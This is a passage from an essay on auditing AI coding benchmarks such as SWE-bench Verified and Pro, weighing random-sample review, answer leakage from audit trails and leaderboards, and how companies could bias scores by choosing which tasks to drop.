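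Reviewing a random sample would take less work. If reviewers examined 100 tasks and found 30 faulty, they could report a fault rate of 30%, plus or minus about 9 points. Unlike OpenAI's audit, this would also catch faults in tasks that an automatic filter had missed. But it wouldn't identify the faulty tasks outside the sample, so the second score would be based on only about 70 sound tasks.

The second objection is that an audit trail can give away answers. An entry for pylint-4551 would have to say that the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which is the information a model needs to pass. Even ordinary leaderboards leak information. *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes how every submission to a leaderboard for search systems reveals something about the held-out test data. A team can use each result to adjust its next submission,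 and labels for individual tasks would make that easier.

This problem is less serious when the tasks are already public. Anyone can read the tests in SWE-bench Verified, so listing their hidden requirements would reveal little new. OpenAI has already paid for its audits of Verified and Pro, so publishing the labels for each task would cost it little more. The case for a full trail is strong for benchmarks like these.

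As a compromise, makers of private benchmarks could publish the number and kinds of faults, let an outside reviewer inspect a random sample in confidence, and release the tasks once they retire them. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, but that is better than relying only on a company grading its own product.

The second score can mislead if a company decides which tasks are faulty after seeing where its model failed, because it can remove the failures and call the remaining tasks clean. Auditors still need to see some attempts, but they could use attempts by several companies' models, hide which model made each one, and look at passing solutions as well as failing ones. Dropping tasks also makes the score slightly less precise. Without the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents and researcher judged broken, the margin of error for a score of 80% on SWE-Bench Pro would grow from about 2.9 to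 3.4 percentage points.
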